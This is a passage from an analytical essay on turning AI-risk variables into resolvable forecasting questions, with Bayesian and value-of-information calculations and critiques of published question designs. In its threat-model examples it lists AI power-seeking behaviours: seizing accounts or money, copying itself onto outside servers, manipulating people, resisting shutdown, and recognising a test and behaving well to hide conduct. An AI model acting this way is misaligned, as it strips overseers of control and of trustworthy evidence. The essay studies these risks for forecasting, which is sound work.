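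Suppose a question had asked whether any AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, so naming ARC Prize as the judge would not have settled the answer. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness. One could reply that the harness only lets the model use its own earlier reasoning.

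Which score should count depends on the variable the question is for, so a question-writer who hasn't decided on the variable has no good way to choose. A question that compares models from different companies needs the same harness for all of them. But variable A in the three-step model from the first section is whether companies widely deploy agents that run long projects unsupervised. The better test for that variable is the one closest to how companies run their agents, which may well be the adapted setup.

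Writers can try to specify the setup in advance. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted that AI would play a video game as hard as *Pokémon* at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, using a generic harness with no more "hand-holding" than an existing one. This rules out the most obvious ways of cheating, but someone still has to judge whether one harness gives more help than the other.

Even in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, an AI can solve only part of a problem. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, asks for a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has mass greater than zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of the first half.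 The second half was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

If a question had asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of that October, solving half of one would not have counted on a strict reading, because the official problem has both parts. But if the question was meant to track AI's ability to do original mathematics, "no" would have been a badly misleading answer. Criteria that required only "major progress" would have avoided the misleading "no", but would have led to an argument about what counts as major.

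### What the trade-off costs

At Tetlock's 2015 talk, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that several small clashes at sea might not mean that China had become more aggressive. Tetlock agreed, and said the clashes only shift the probabilities one way or the other. The size of the shift depends on how much more likely the event is if the variable is true than if it is false.

In the three-step model, M is the power-seeking step, and its probability is 0.25 given wide deployment. Suppose there are two questions about M, again with invented numbers. The relevant question is whether a panel of experts will conclude that such power-seeking has happened. The answer will be "yes" 80% of the time if M is true and 20% of the time if M is false. The clear but remote question is whether an AI agent will pass a certain score on a named benchmark. The answer will be "yes" 60% of the time if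 M is true and 50% if M is false, because more capable agents are only slightly more likely to seek power.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of M after each answer. For a "yes" to the relevant question, one divides the probability that M is true and the answer is "yes" by the total probability of a "yes":

P(M | yes) = (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

The same calculation gives the other three results. The last column shows the chance of catastrophe, which starts at 2%. We calculate it by multiplying through the rest of the model, keeping the probabilities of A and F unchanged.

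| Question | M after "yes" | M after "no" | Chance of catastrophe after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (80% / 20%) | 0.57 | 0.08 | 4.6% / 0.6% |
| Clear but remote (60% / 50%) | 0.29 | 0.21 | 2.3% / 1.7% |

The ratio of the two percentages in brackets is the likelihood ratio of a "yes". It is 4 for the relevant question and 1.2 for the remote one. A ratio of 1 would leave M unchanged. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which is perfectly clear but has no bearing on AI.

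Better forecasting cannot make up for a weak link between a question and M. Even someone who knew the benchmark score in advance could only move M to 0.29 or 0.21. The relevant question remains informative despite some judging errors. If the panel recorded the wrong answer one time in ten, a "yes" would still raise M to 0.49.

Even a panel's failure to agree can be evidence about M. Suppose the panel deadlocks 40% of the time if M is true, because real power-seeking tends to produce borderline incidents, and 20% of the time if M is false. A deadlock would then raise the probability of M from 0.25 to 0.40. A forecasting site that cancels the question and records nothing loses this evidence.

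The 80% and the 20% are judgements, because nobody has a record of past cases in which M was known to be true or false. So a forecaster can be quite sure how a question resolved and still have little idea what the answer implies.

### How much vagueness to accept

The arithmetic supports accepting some vagueness if it makes the link to the variable much closer. A judge with some discretion can also deal with developments that no question-writer foresaw, such as a new kind of harness. Some vague questions can also be given definite answers. Tetlock describes a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to ask forecasters whether a panel of experts will believe, at the end of 2016, that Russia has become more aggressive than it was in 2015. The question resolves on the panel's opinion, so nobody has to define "more aggressive". McCaslin and colleagues take a similar approach when they ask whether an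 aligned AGI will exist by 2070, a question that relies partly on surveys of experts.

Karger and colleagues go further and score forecasters on how well they predict one another. In this method, called reciprocal scoring, organisers randomly divide excellent forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. Scores are available within days, even for a question about 2100. They would pair every question that resolves slowly with a reciprocally scored one. They cite earlier experiments in which people who predicted other forecasters' answers were often as accurate as people who predicted the events.

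Forecasting tournaments exist because pundits can explain away a vague prediction when it fails. Tetlock and colleagues made a related complaint about psychology, where researchers have so much freedom in operationalising their ideas that people can argue endlessly over whether a theory has had a fair test. Vague wording, such as Carlsmith's "much harder", also prevents a modeller from telling what two forecasters disagree about.

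When experts resolve a question, forecasters also have to predict how those experts will judge it. Another commenter on the "weak AGI" market, which required agreement among "industry experts", refused to bet because such experts are biased. Bias is a more serious problem than occasional carelessness. Suppose a panel already worried about AI would report power-seeking 90% of the time if M is true and 50% of the time if it is false, while a panel of sceptics would report it 40% and 5% of the time. A "yes" from the worried panel raises the probability of M from 0.25 to only 0.38, while a "yes" from the sceptics raises it to 0.73. Forecasters who don't know who will sit on the panel can't know how much its answer should change their estimate of M. Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness because, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge, two teams can agree by making the same mistake.

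They recommend asking a mix of questions, some that resolve rigorously but may not be very relevant, and others that are plainly relevant but may be hard to resolve. The clear questions show which forecasters are accurate, and the relevant ones provide estimates for the variables that matter. This seems right for a variable like M, as long as whoever asks the vaguer questions names the judges in advance and has them publish their reasons.

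This assumes that people who do well on the clear questions are also worth listening to on the others. Karger and colleagues expect accuracy to decline as questions extend further into the future, but concede that nobody yet knows how quickly.

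## How is a variable turned into a question that can be resolved?

Suppose a forecaster wants evidence about M, the power-seeking step in the three-step model. Writing a question about it takes six steps:

1. Write the variable out in full, including its conditions. M is whether some AI agents seek power in high-stakes ways that their developers did not intend, given that companies have widely deployed such agents.
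2. List observable events that M would cause. Agents might take over accounts that nobody gave them access to, or copy themselves onto outside servers. Companies might then withdraw products, and regulators might open inquiries.
3. Draft several rival questions from the list before choosing one.
4. For each draft, think of ways it could produce a false yes or a false no.
5. Set the thresholds and the deadline so that neither answer is almost certain in advance.
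6. Name the source that will settle the question, or the people who will judge it.

McCaslin and colleagues used a similar process to turn ideas from expert interviews into questions. The experts supplied only prompts, which were rough descriptions of events that would change their minds about AI risk. The team thought that drafting detailed criteria would waste interview time and was not what experts did best. A question-writer drafted several versions of each question, colleagues commented on them, and the interviewer had the final say.

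Their template has two goals. A question should capture as much of the prompt's intent as possible while staying easy to resolve. It should also be as informative as possible, which can mean moving a threshold or dropping a condition that makes one answer too likely. Writers compare the drafts on five criteria:

- how much of what matters in the prompt the question captures
- how efficiently it does so
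- which false yeses and false noes come readily to mind
- how clear-cut and practical it would be to resolve
- how much mental effort it demands of forecasters

When a prompt describes something very unlikely, changing it to make a "yes" more likely also makes a "yes" less alarming. One interviewee imagined the heads of safety teams at leading AI organisations putting the chance of extinction at 95% if someone trained advanced AI with existing techniques. The finished question needs a median answer of only 50%. Another prompt was too easy to satisfy, because it described AI autonomously buying more than $1 million of goods or services a year, which a single large company's software might do. One route to a "yes" in the finished question requires AI products for making purchases to earn at least $10 billion or have a million users.

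### The administrative disempowerment question

This question began with an interviewee's idea of a "warning shot". In the prompt, AI locks many people out of an important area of administration, for example by blacklisting them. This does significant harm, and the response is inadequate. The finished question resolves "yes" if at least one of five things happens by 2030. Four of the five have an existing restriction as a reference point.

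| What AI systems do | Threshold | Existing restriction | Threshold relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block access to financial assets | 1% of a country's population, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 | 0.8 times, at one account per person |
| Stop citizens voting in a liberal democracy's national election | 5% of voting-age citizens | Felony convictions bar about 2.5% of US adults from voting | 2 times |
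| Restrict movement | More than 3% of residents, for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 names in 2016 | 120 times |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population, for three months | None given | |
| Legally restrict access to some housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens, for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry | 25 times |

The reference points help forecasters, but they also show how uneven the thresholds are. AI would have to restrict the movement of 120 times the share of the population that the No Fly List did. But UK banks have already frozen enough accounts in a year to pass the 1% mark, if each belonged to a different person. For the question to resolve "yes", the freezes would also have to last a year and AI would have to be responsible for them. If banks hand over their fraud checks to AI, that could happen through fairly ordinary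 automation.

Offering five routes to a "yes" makes that outcome less improbable. If each had a 2% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. Having several routes also reduces the risk of a false "no", since nobody knows in advance which area AI might disrupt. However, forecasters have to think about five different questions, and a "yes" alone doesn't show which event happened.

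The finished question omits the prompt's references to significant harm and inadequate response. The minimum durations partly make up for the second omission, because a mistake that lasts a year has gone uncorrected for that long. But the question doesn't require the AI to act against the wishes of the people running it. It could resolve "yes" if a government used AI to keep its opponents from voting, even though the government would be using AI for repression rather than losing control of it.

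The internet clause is even broader, because it covers restrictions on "parts or functions" of the internet that are legal at the time. A popular social network that used AI to estimate users' ages and turn children away might satisfy it in any country where children make up more than a tenth of the population. Requiring that the AI's operators did not intend the restriction would exclude both cases. Even without that requirement, both superforecasters and experts rated this question the most informative of those they assessed that resolve by 2030.

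### The power-seeking behaviour question

The prompt for this question was short: conflicts that cause people to shut down an AI system. The finished version asks whether, by 2050, AI developers will try to disable or destroy a system that they created and that cost at least $5 million to develop. They can do so by choice or because a regulator forces them. The system must first have done at least one of these things autonomously:

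- acquired a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken over a bank account or crypto wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting for it
- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- spread itself, or tried to get round limits on its activities
- hacked something

Requiring a shutdown attempt filters out incidents that nobody took seriously. But the question also resolves "no" if a developer discovers such behaviour and retrains the system or adds safeguards instead, or if the system makes too much money for its developer to switch it off.

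The $5 million threshold excludes small experiments. For comparison, the writers cite an estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, cost $35 million to train. McCaslin and colleagues' short summary of the question can be read as requiring the shutdown to cost $5 million, but the full criteria apply the figure to development. One drawback is that the threshold also excludes a dangerous agent that somebody builds cheaply by adapting a free model.

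The word "after" is a more serious flaw. If a model hacked something during a test in 2030 and its developer retired it in 2032 because it was out of date, the question would arguably resolve "yes". The criteria also don't require the behaviour to be unauthorised, so an agent that opens a bank account on its owner's instructions might count. Replacing "after" with "because" and adding "without permission" would fix both problems, although someone would then have to judge the developer's reasons.

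The 2050 deadline gives a rare event time to happen, but a forecaster who wants to know about agents deployed by 2035 can't wait that long for a "no". The criteria also don't name a source or judge. An AI company could disable a system without telling anyone, and outsiders would record a "no".

### Common faults and shared definitions

Question-writers keep rediscovering these faults. In 2019 a project called Parallel Forecast released 76 questions about AI progress and a list of ways its own and other people's questions had failed. Some questions resolve on an event that fits the wording but not the intention. For instance, a question about deaths in the South China Sea, meant to track military tension, could resolve "yes" because a warship accidentally hit a fishing boat.

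Other questions, such as whether an AI will play the video game *Angry Birds* better than any human, depend mainly on whether anyone tries to build such an AI.

The project also warned about questions with badly chosen parameters. A question about when AI could do 100% of jobs may have a very different answer from one about 99.999%, because a few unusual jobs could remain unautomated for uninteresting reasons. A question about whether the world will spend less than $100 trillion on AI research in a year is useless because everyone already knows the answer.

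Some questions reward dishonest answers. A forecaster who wants a good score should give the lowest allowed probability that the world will end by some date, whatever they believe, because nobody will be around to collect the reward if it does. The ultimate question about human extinction has this problem.

Writing criteria that avoid these problems can take many hours, so Parallel Forecast created an AI Forecasting Dictionary so that writers could reuse one another's work. Its definition of "automatable" requires a machine to outperform a median worker with up to six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times the cost of employing that worker. Writers cite a numbered version of the dictionary in each question, so later improvements don't change what earlier forecasters were predicting. They mark any term they use in a different sense.

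A shared definition can still be wrong for a particular variable. If a job counts as "automatable" even when AI does it at up to 10,000 times the cost, it can meet the definition long before any employer would automate it. That definition may suit a variable about what AI can do, but not one about unemployment. *Open Problems*, one of the dictionary's pages, considers whether to give "AGI" one definition or several numbered ones. Several definitions would let writers choose the one that fits their variable, but would make forecasts harder to compare.

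In 2023, the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website published a later list, *AI safety forecasting questions*, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned to improve its models of AI progress. The list takes a different approach to questions that are hard to resolve, sorting the most important questions by the work they need. Some suit a forecasting tournament, and others a rough calculation, a research project or data collection. Another group look like forecasting questions but may never resolve.

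One question in this last group is close to M. It asks how likely the first model trained with 10 times the computing power of GPT-4, or some larger multiple, is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The answer depends on how much safety work and regulation there has been by then. The list gives two ways to handle this. Forecasters could assume a median scenario, which is easier to think about, but each would imagine a different one. Or they could average over all scenarios, weighted by probability, which is better defined but harder.

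The list also includes 14 questions directly about the variables in Ajeya Cotra's timelines model, such as how many years it will take for the price of computing power to halve. A question about what value a variable "should" take matches the variable exactly, but forecasters have no event to check their answers against. Another question is how much computing power per dollar Nvidia's most advanced chip will offer in 2025. It covers only one chip in one year, but anyone can check the answer.

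### Judges, and forecasts of other people's forecasts

When no published record can settle a question, its writer can appoint judges. Parallel Forecast set up a resolution council of volunteer AI researchers, and one of its tasks was to judge what AI could have done if anyone had tried. Suppose someone in 2000 forecast that by 2020 an AI would have learned to play Othello better than any human, purely by playing against itself. The methods existed by 2020, but if nobody had applied them to Othello, the forecast would count as wrong. The council could instead say whether it was at least 95% confident that an attempt would have succeeded. This approach separates what AI can do from what people choose to do with it, and would have helped with the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement in Metaculus's "weak AGI" question.

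McCaslin and colleagues made Carlsmith the judge of a question related to his first premise. It resolves "yes" if, by 2030, he says that he is at least 90% confident that an APS system exists. If he is unavailable, a panel takes his place. This is a good way to settle what counts as an APS system, since Carlsmith coined the term. But forecasters also have to predict how cautious he will be, and the question could resolve "no" even if he is 85% confident that one exists.

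A panel can also receive a question that is no easier than the original. Another of the institute's questions is about AI systems killing more than a million people, followed by an inadequate response. To resolve it, a panel has to decide whether the response cut the chance of a similar disaster in the next three years by less than 10%. This judgment is itself a forecast that nobody would be able to score.

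Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict one another's answers. This also makes questions about the end of the world less of a problem, because forecasters can receive their scores without waiting to see whether it happens.

Predicting someone's opinion is different from giving one's own, and even specialists can confuse the two. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of its panel would say, in 2030, that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress best matched events. The average answer was 23%, and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it corrected the research paper and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project.

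An expert's forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can differ from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. If the scoring rule uses squared errors, her best answer is her average expectation, 26% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1). If the rule uses absolute errors, her best answer is 10%. Another expert might say 26% because he expects about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happens, so nobody could infer his view of AI from his answer. The institute could have avoided the confusion by also asking experts for their own probability of rapid progress, even though it could not score those answers.

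### How a regular survey asks

That question came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a roughly monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Each survey has five or six questions and should take experts 30 to 40 minutes. The questions cover what goes into AI (such as investment and electricity), what AI can do, how widely people use it, its effects on society, and broad scenarios that combine several outcomes. The first four categories roughly follow the path from cause to consequence in a risk model, which makes it easier to match a question to a variable.

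LEAP forecasters give a probability for yes-or-no events. For many quantities, they give a median and their 25th and 75th percentile estimates, which helps avoid the problem of badly chosen thresholds. To ask whether AI will score above 80% on a mathematics benchmark, a question writer has to guess in advance that 80% will be an informative threshold. If the writer instead asks what the highest score will be, the answers can be used to work out rough probabilities for many thresholds.

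Forecasters also receive past figures, which may later be revised. LEAP told its respondents that generative AI had assisted with 2% of US work hours. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If a question had asked whether the share would double, the revision would have changed the answer, so the resolution criteria should specify which version of the data to use.

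Some LEAP questions are explicitly indicators. The fourth survey asked about the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* calls performance on such tasks a useful indicator of AI's potential to improve itself. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth survey was the first to repeat a question from the original survey, about AI's impact on society by 2040. A repeated question has to keep its original wording, including any faults, because otherwise nobody could tell whether different answers came from the new wording or from experts changing their minds.

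### Promises too vague to break

Whether AI companies keep their safety promises bears on F, the step in which attempts to correct the agents fail. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* describes an attempt to write a question about this. Vague wording in the companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous, made this difficult. Google DeepMind described measures that it "may" apply. OpenAI said that if a model reached a critical level of risk, the company would "focus our efforts" on solving the problem. Anthropic promised security that would make it "unlikely" that attackers without state backing could steal a model, but did not say how unlikely or in whose opinion.

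The proposed solution is to count only firm conditions on development, release or security that follow the words "will", "shall" or "commit to". A company breaks such a commitment if it formally withdraws or weakens it, or if credible evidence shows that the company failed to carry it out. The company gets the benefit of any doubt. For example, Anthropic would break its commitment about theft only if credible reports showed that its leaders thought theft was not unlikely and the company then made no attempt to improve security.

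This question is precise enough to resolve, but it treats similar failures differently. It resolves "yes" if a company openly weakens a promise, but "no" if the company leaves the promise in place and makes only a token effort to keep it. The question therefore partly measures how open companies are about changing their minds. A company could also avoid a "yes" by writing "we intend to" instead of "we will". Separate questions about published changes and failures to comply would be more informative, although resolving the second would still depend on whistleblowers or auditors.

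The question also has a date error that a second reader would probably have noticed. It closes at the end of 2027, but its definition includes commitments that companies make up to the end of 2028.

### Questions written by language models

Language models can now do much of this drafting and checking. Bosse and colleagues gave AI agents 2,500 news articles and company forecasts as starting points. One agent searched the web and proposed rough questions, and another added resolution criteria. Others checked whether each question was worth asking, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. The agents wrote 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. The agents needed web access because without it they invented sources and asked, for example, whether a space mission would launch in 2025 when its organisers had already postponed it to 2026.

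A human expert then checked 100 of the surviving questions and found three that should have been cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the full set needed cancelling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The lower rate is encouraging, but with a sample of 100 the true rate could be between about 1% and 8%, and the Metaculus questions covered different subjects. AI agents also resolved the questions, with about 95% accuracy.

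Many of their difficulties involved proving that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US government would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. The agents got it wrong because they took a lack of news reports to mean that there were no additions. Any "no" on the power-seeking behaviour question would have the same weakness.

*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) started from research on subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, which is closer to what a risk modeller needs. The system estimates whether ten independent readers would agree on how each question resolved. One agent then criticises the question as a peer reviewer would, another looks for loopholes and ways the source might fail, and a third repairs or discards the question. In the cybersecurity project, 75 drafts yielded three finished questions.

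The system scores questions on importance, neglect, urgency and other criteria, but it does not estimate how much more likely a "yes" would be if a particular variable were true. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions for testing AI forecasters, so they also treated relevance to decisions as secondary. Language models are therefore most useful for producing competing drafts and finding loopholes in them. Someone still has to choose the variable and check that the question tracks it.

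### Three candidate questions about M

The table below applies the six steps to M in three ways. All three questions need a clause that cancels them if companies have not widely deployed the agents by the end of 2030. Otherwise, a "no" might only mean that there were few agents to misbehave. The clause could define wide deployment as at least 100 of the 500 largest US companies reporting that agents run projects of a week or longer without supervision.

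The 2030 deadline gives an early result, but a "no" would be weak evidence about agents that companies deploy later. The panel's question is the closest to M. The other two would show whether the panel's verdict agrees with evidence that anyone can check.

| | Company report | Panel verdict | Controlled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event that M might cause | A company catches an agent exceeding its authority and withdraws it | Enough evidence accumulates to convince informed outsiders | Agents seize power in a simulated workplace when they get the chance |
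| Draft question | Will any of five named AI companies report withdrawing a deployed agent because it took control of money, computing power or accounts without permission? | Will at least five of seven named judges conclude that deployed agents sought power in high-stakes ways that their developers did not intend? | Will the most widely used agent take control of money, computing power or accounts without permission in a simulated workplace? |
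| False yes | A software bug made the agent overspend | Judges who were already worried read too much into unclear incidents | The agent misunderstood what it had permission to do |
| False no | The company repairs the agent quietly | Companies withhold the evidence, or agents conceal what they did | The agent recognises the test and behaves well |
| Threshold and date | At least $1 million in money or resources, by 31 December 2030 | Events from 2028 to 2030, with a verdict by 30 June 2031 | More than 1% of 10,000 simulated projects, in December 2030 |
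| Source or judge | The five companies' public statements and regulatory filings | A panel appointed before 2028, whose members publish their reasons | An independent testing institute, using a version of the test fixed in advance |

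## How can we measure what a question tells us about the risk?

Each of the three candidate questions about M has two possible answers, and each answer would change the estimated chance of catastrophe by a different amount. A single number that accounts for both answers and their probabilities makes it easier to choose between the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief about the ultimate question.

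### The formula

Let U be the event in the ultimate question, which here is catastrophe, and let C be a "yes" to the forecasting question. VOI depends on four probabilities:

- P(U), the forecaster's present probability of catastrophe
- P(C), the probability that the question resolves "yes"
- P(U | C), the probability of catastrophe after a "yes"
- P(U | not C), the probability of catastrophe after a "no"

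The institute measures the size of a single change of belief with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. When a probability moves from p to q, the divergence is:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as the two move apart. It can be interpreted using the log score, an alternative to the Brier score that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. If q is the correct probability, the KL divergence is the average gain in log score from forecasting q instead of p.

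McCaslin and colleagues define VOI as the average of this gain over the two answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

Statisticians know this quantity as the mutual information between U and C. Mutual information compares the probability of each combination of U and C with the probability it would have if the two were unrelated. For catastrophe together with a "yes", the term is:

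P(U and C) × log( P(U and C) / (P(U) × P(C)) )

Since P(U and C) equals P(C) × P(U | C), the P(C) inside the logarithm cancels. This leaves P(C) × P(U | C) × log(P(U | C) / P(U)), which is the first term of the VOI formula. The other three combinations give the remaining terms. VOI is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the answer is independent of U.

A raw VOI is hard to interpret because it depends on how unsure the forecaster was to begin with. The usual measure of that uncertainty is entropy:

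H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Learning for certain whether U will happen has a VOI of exactly H(U), and no question can do better. Dividing by this maximum gives the percentage of maximum VOI (POM VOI), the share of the uncertainty about U that the forecaster expects the question to remove:

POM VOI = VOI / H(U)

The adjustment makes a large difference, because the greatest possible VOI is about 70 times as large for someone who puts catastrophe at 25% as for someone who puts it at 0.1%. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used these measures in a project that paired people worried about AI with sceptics.

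In the project's own example, a forecaster gives a 20% probability to catastrophe, 35% to a "yes", and 28% to catastrophe after a "yes". The formulas reproduce the example's results, a VOI of 0.0045 and a POM VOI of 2.08%. That VOI uses base-10 logarithms. The calculations below use base 2, which gives VOI in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. POM VOI is the same in any base. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* labels its VOI figures as bits, but its printed code uses base 10, so the figures are too small by a factor of 3.3.

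### The two questions about M

Suppose companies deploy the agents, so A is true. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, which has an entropy of 0.169 bits. The two questions here are the ones compared earlier, the relevant one about a panel's verdict and the clear but remote one about a benchmark score.

A "yes" to the relevant question has a probability of 0.35 and would raise the chance of catastrophe to 0.057, a KL divergence of 0.0226 bits. A "no" would lower the chance to 0.0077, a divergence of 0.0121 bits.

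VOI = 0.35 × 0.0226 + 0.65 × 0.0121 ≈ 0.0158 bits

POM VOI = 0.0158 / 0.169 ≈ 9.3%

| What the forecaster learns | P(C) | Catastrophe after "yes" / "no" | POM VOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether M is true | 0.25 | 10% / 0% | 30% |
| Relevant question | 0.35 | 5.7% / 0.77% | 9.3% |
| Relevant question, judges wrong one time in ten | 0.38 | 4.9% / 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Relevant question, judges wrong one time in five | 0.41 | 4.1% / 1.4% | 3.3% |
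| Clear but remote question | 0.525 | 2.9% / 2.1% | 0.25% |

Judges who are wrong one time in five record a "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if M is true, and 0.32 if it is false. These errors reduce the relevant question's value by about two-thirds, but the question still removes 13 times as much uncertainty as the benchmark question does with perfect judging.

Learning M for certain would remove only 30% of the uncertainty about catastrophe, because the model gives correction a 90% chance of working if the agents seek power. This figure, shown in the top row, is the most that any question can remove if it bears on catastrophe only through M.

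A POM VOI of 9.3% is an average over both answers, and one of them can leave the forecaster less sure. After a "yes", the entropy of U rises from 0.169 bits to 0.316, because the probability of U rises from 2.5% to 5.7%, which is closer to an even chance. After a "no", the entropy falls to 0.065. The weighted average is 0.153, and the VOI is the difference between that and the starting figure. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues wrongly equate the KL divergence after a "yes" with the fall in entropy. In this example the divergence is 0.023 bits, while the entropy rises by 0.147. The divergence and the fall in entropy are equal only when averaged over both answers, but VOI is such an average, so the error does not affect their results.

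The choice of logarithms matters more. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%. With squared errors, as in the Brier score, the larger move would count 900 times as much as the smaller. With KL divergence it still counts about nine times as much. The smaller move counts more only after dividing by the entropy of the starting belief, as POM VOI does (4.9% against 0.8%), so their reason is an argument for POM VOI. A version of POM VOI built on squared errors would give the relevant question 2.3% instead of 9.3%.

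### Dramatic events that will probably not happen

We can expect to learn little about the risk from a question about a very unlikely event, even a spectacular one. People tend to think of spectacular events when asked what would change their minds about AI. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would raise the forecaster's probability of catastrophe from 2.5% to 50%. Its POM VOI is only 1.0%, about a ninth of the relevant question's, because the forecaster will almost certainly see a "no", which lowers the estimate only to 2.45%.

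A question can still score high when a "yes" is unlikely. One of McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters gave a 0.5% chance of a "yes" to the administrative disempowerment question, which is about AI shutting people out of banking, voting and the like. A "yes" would have raised this forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question's POM VOI is 25%, far higher than that of the relevant question about M.

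The two cases differ in how much of the total risk comes from scenarios in which the event occurs. In the invented case, the probability that both the event and the catastrophe occur is 0.1% × 50% = 0.05%, which is a fiftieth of the 2.5% total. For the superforecaster, it is 0.5% × 10%, also 0.05%, but that is half of the 0.1% total. The superforecaster thinks that if AI causes extinction, there is a 50% chance that something like administrative disempowerment will have come first.

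### One question, many scores

All four inputs are somebody's beliefs, so a question's VOI depends on who is answering it. A forecaster who expects the worried panel from the earlier comparison, which reports power-seeking half the time even when M is false, would get a POM VOI of 4.9% from the relevant question. A forecaster who sees no connection between the question and the risk would get a VOI of zero. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data, a participant under the alias Eve gives a 3% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of "yes" on a question about severe AI-assisted cyberattacks. Her extinction forecast would still be 3% after a "yes", so the question's VOI for her is zero.

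People can also read the same question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues report a suggestion that, when a question asks about AI resisting shutdown, someone who already fears AI will imagine an alarming "yes", such as a system holding out against a powerful government. A sceptic will imagine an incident that only technically meets the criteria. Their scores will differ because they have different events in mind, even if both reason well.

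The probability of a "yes", P(C), matters just as much as the size of the update. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the worried group's values of P(C). The median sceptic's VOI rose about 120-fold for the question of whether evaluators would find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics would learn a lot from a "yes" but hardly expect one. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such a gap between the two groups' probabilities is an opportunity for a bet.

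A group's score therefore depends on the method used to combine its members' scores. McCaslin and colleagues take the mean of individual POM VOIs, reasoning that an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction. With eight respondents, the superforecaster's score of 25% adds about three percentage points to the mean but would barely move the median. Putting the group's average probabilities into the formula gives neither the mean nor the median of the individual scores.

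### Answers that contradict each other

Both projects asked for only three of the four probabilities and worked out the last:

P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

A forecaster's estimates can contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 2.5% and the probability of a "yes" from the panel at 35%, then says that a "yes" would raise the probability of catastrophe to 10%. But 0.35 × 0.10 is 3.5%, which already exceeds the 2.5% total, so the probability of catastrophe after a "no" would have to be about −1.5%. This mistake is easy to make because 10% is the right figure if M is true, and the forecaster may treat the panel's "yes" as proof of M.

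Coherent answers must satisfy P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U | C). With these numbers, a "yes" can raise the forecaster's probability of U to at most 7.1%. The implied P(U | not C) must also not exceed 1, which matters when U is likely.

McCaslin and colleagues used survey software that checked for the first condition and prompted respondents to revise answers that broke it. The researchers then followed up on any answers that were still incoherent. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for revisions and discarded answers that were still contradictory, which removed six of 647 sets of forecasts. The check removes impossible answers but cannot detect careless ones that happen to be consistent.

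*The promise of conditional forecasting* recommends asking for all four probabilities and keeping any inconsistency, on the view that a question is informative if thinking about it changed someone's mind. In its example, considering a related event moves a forecaster from 10% to 13%. If the forecaster would say 13% after either answer, learning the answer makes no difference, but the formula still gives a POM VOI of 1.4%. The score adds the benefit of thinking about the question, which the forecaster already has, to the benefit of learning the answer. Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod* software has a separate function for each approach, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which one produced them.

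### Small probabilities make the scores unstable

The superforecaster's POM VOI of 25% depends on three small numbers. Changing only the starting probability of extinction from 0.1% to 0.2% would have lowered the POM VOI to 11%. Changing only the probability after a "yes" from 10% to 1% would have lowered it to 0.9%. Few people can tell such small probabilities apart by introspection. One sceptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, whose estimate went from one in 100 million to one in a million, described arguing endlessly over "the appropriate number of zeroes to the right of the decimal point".

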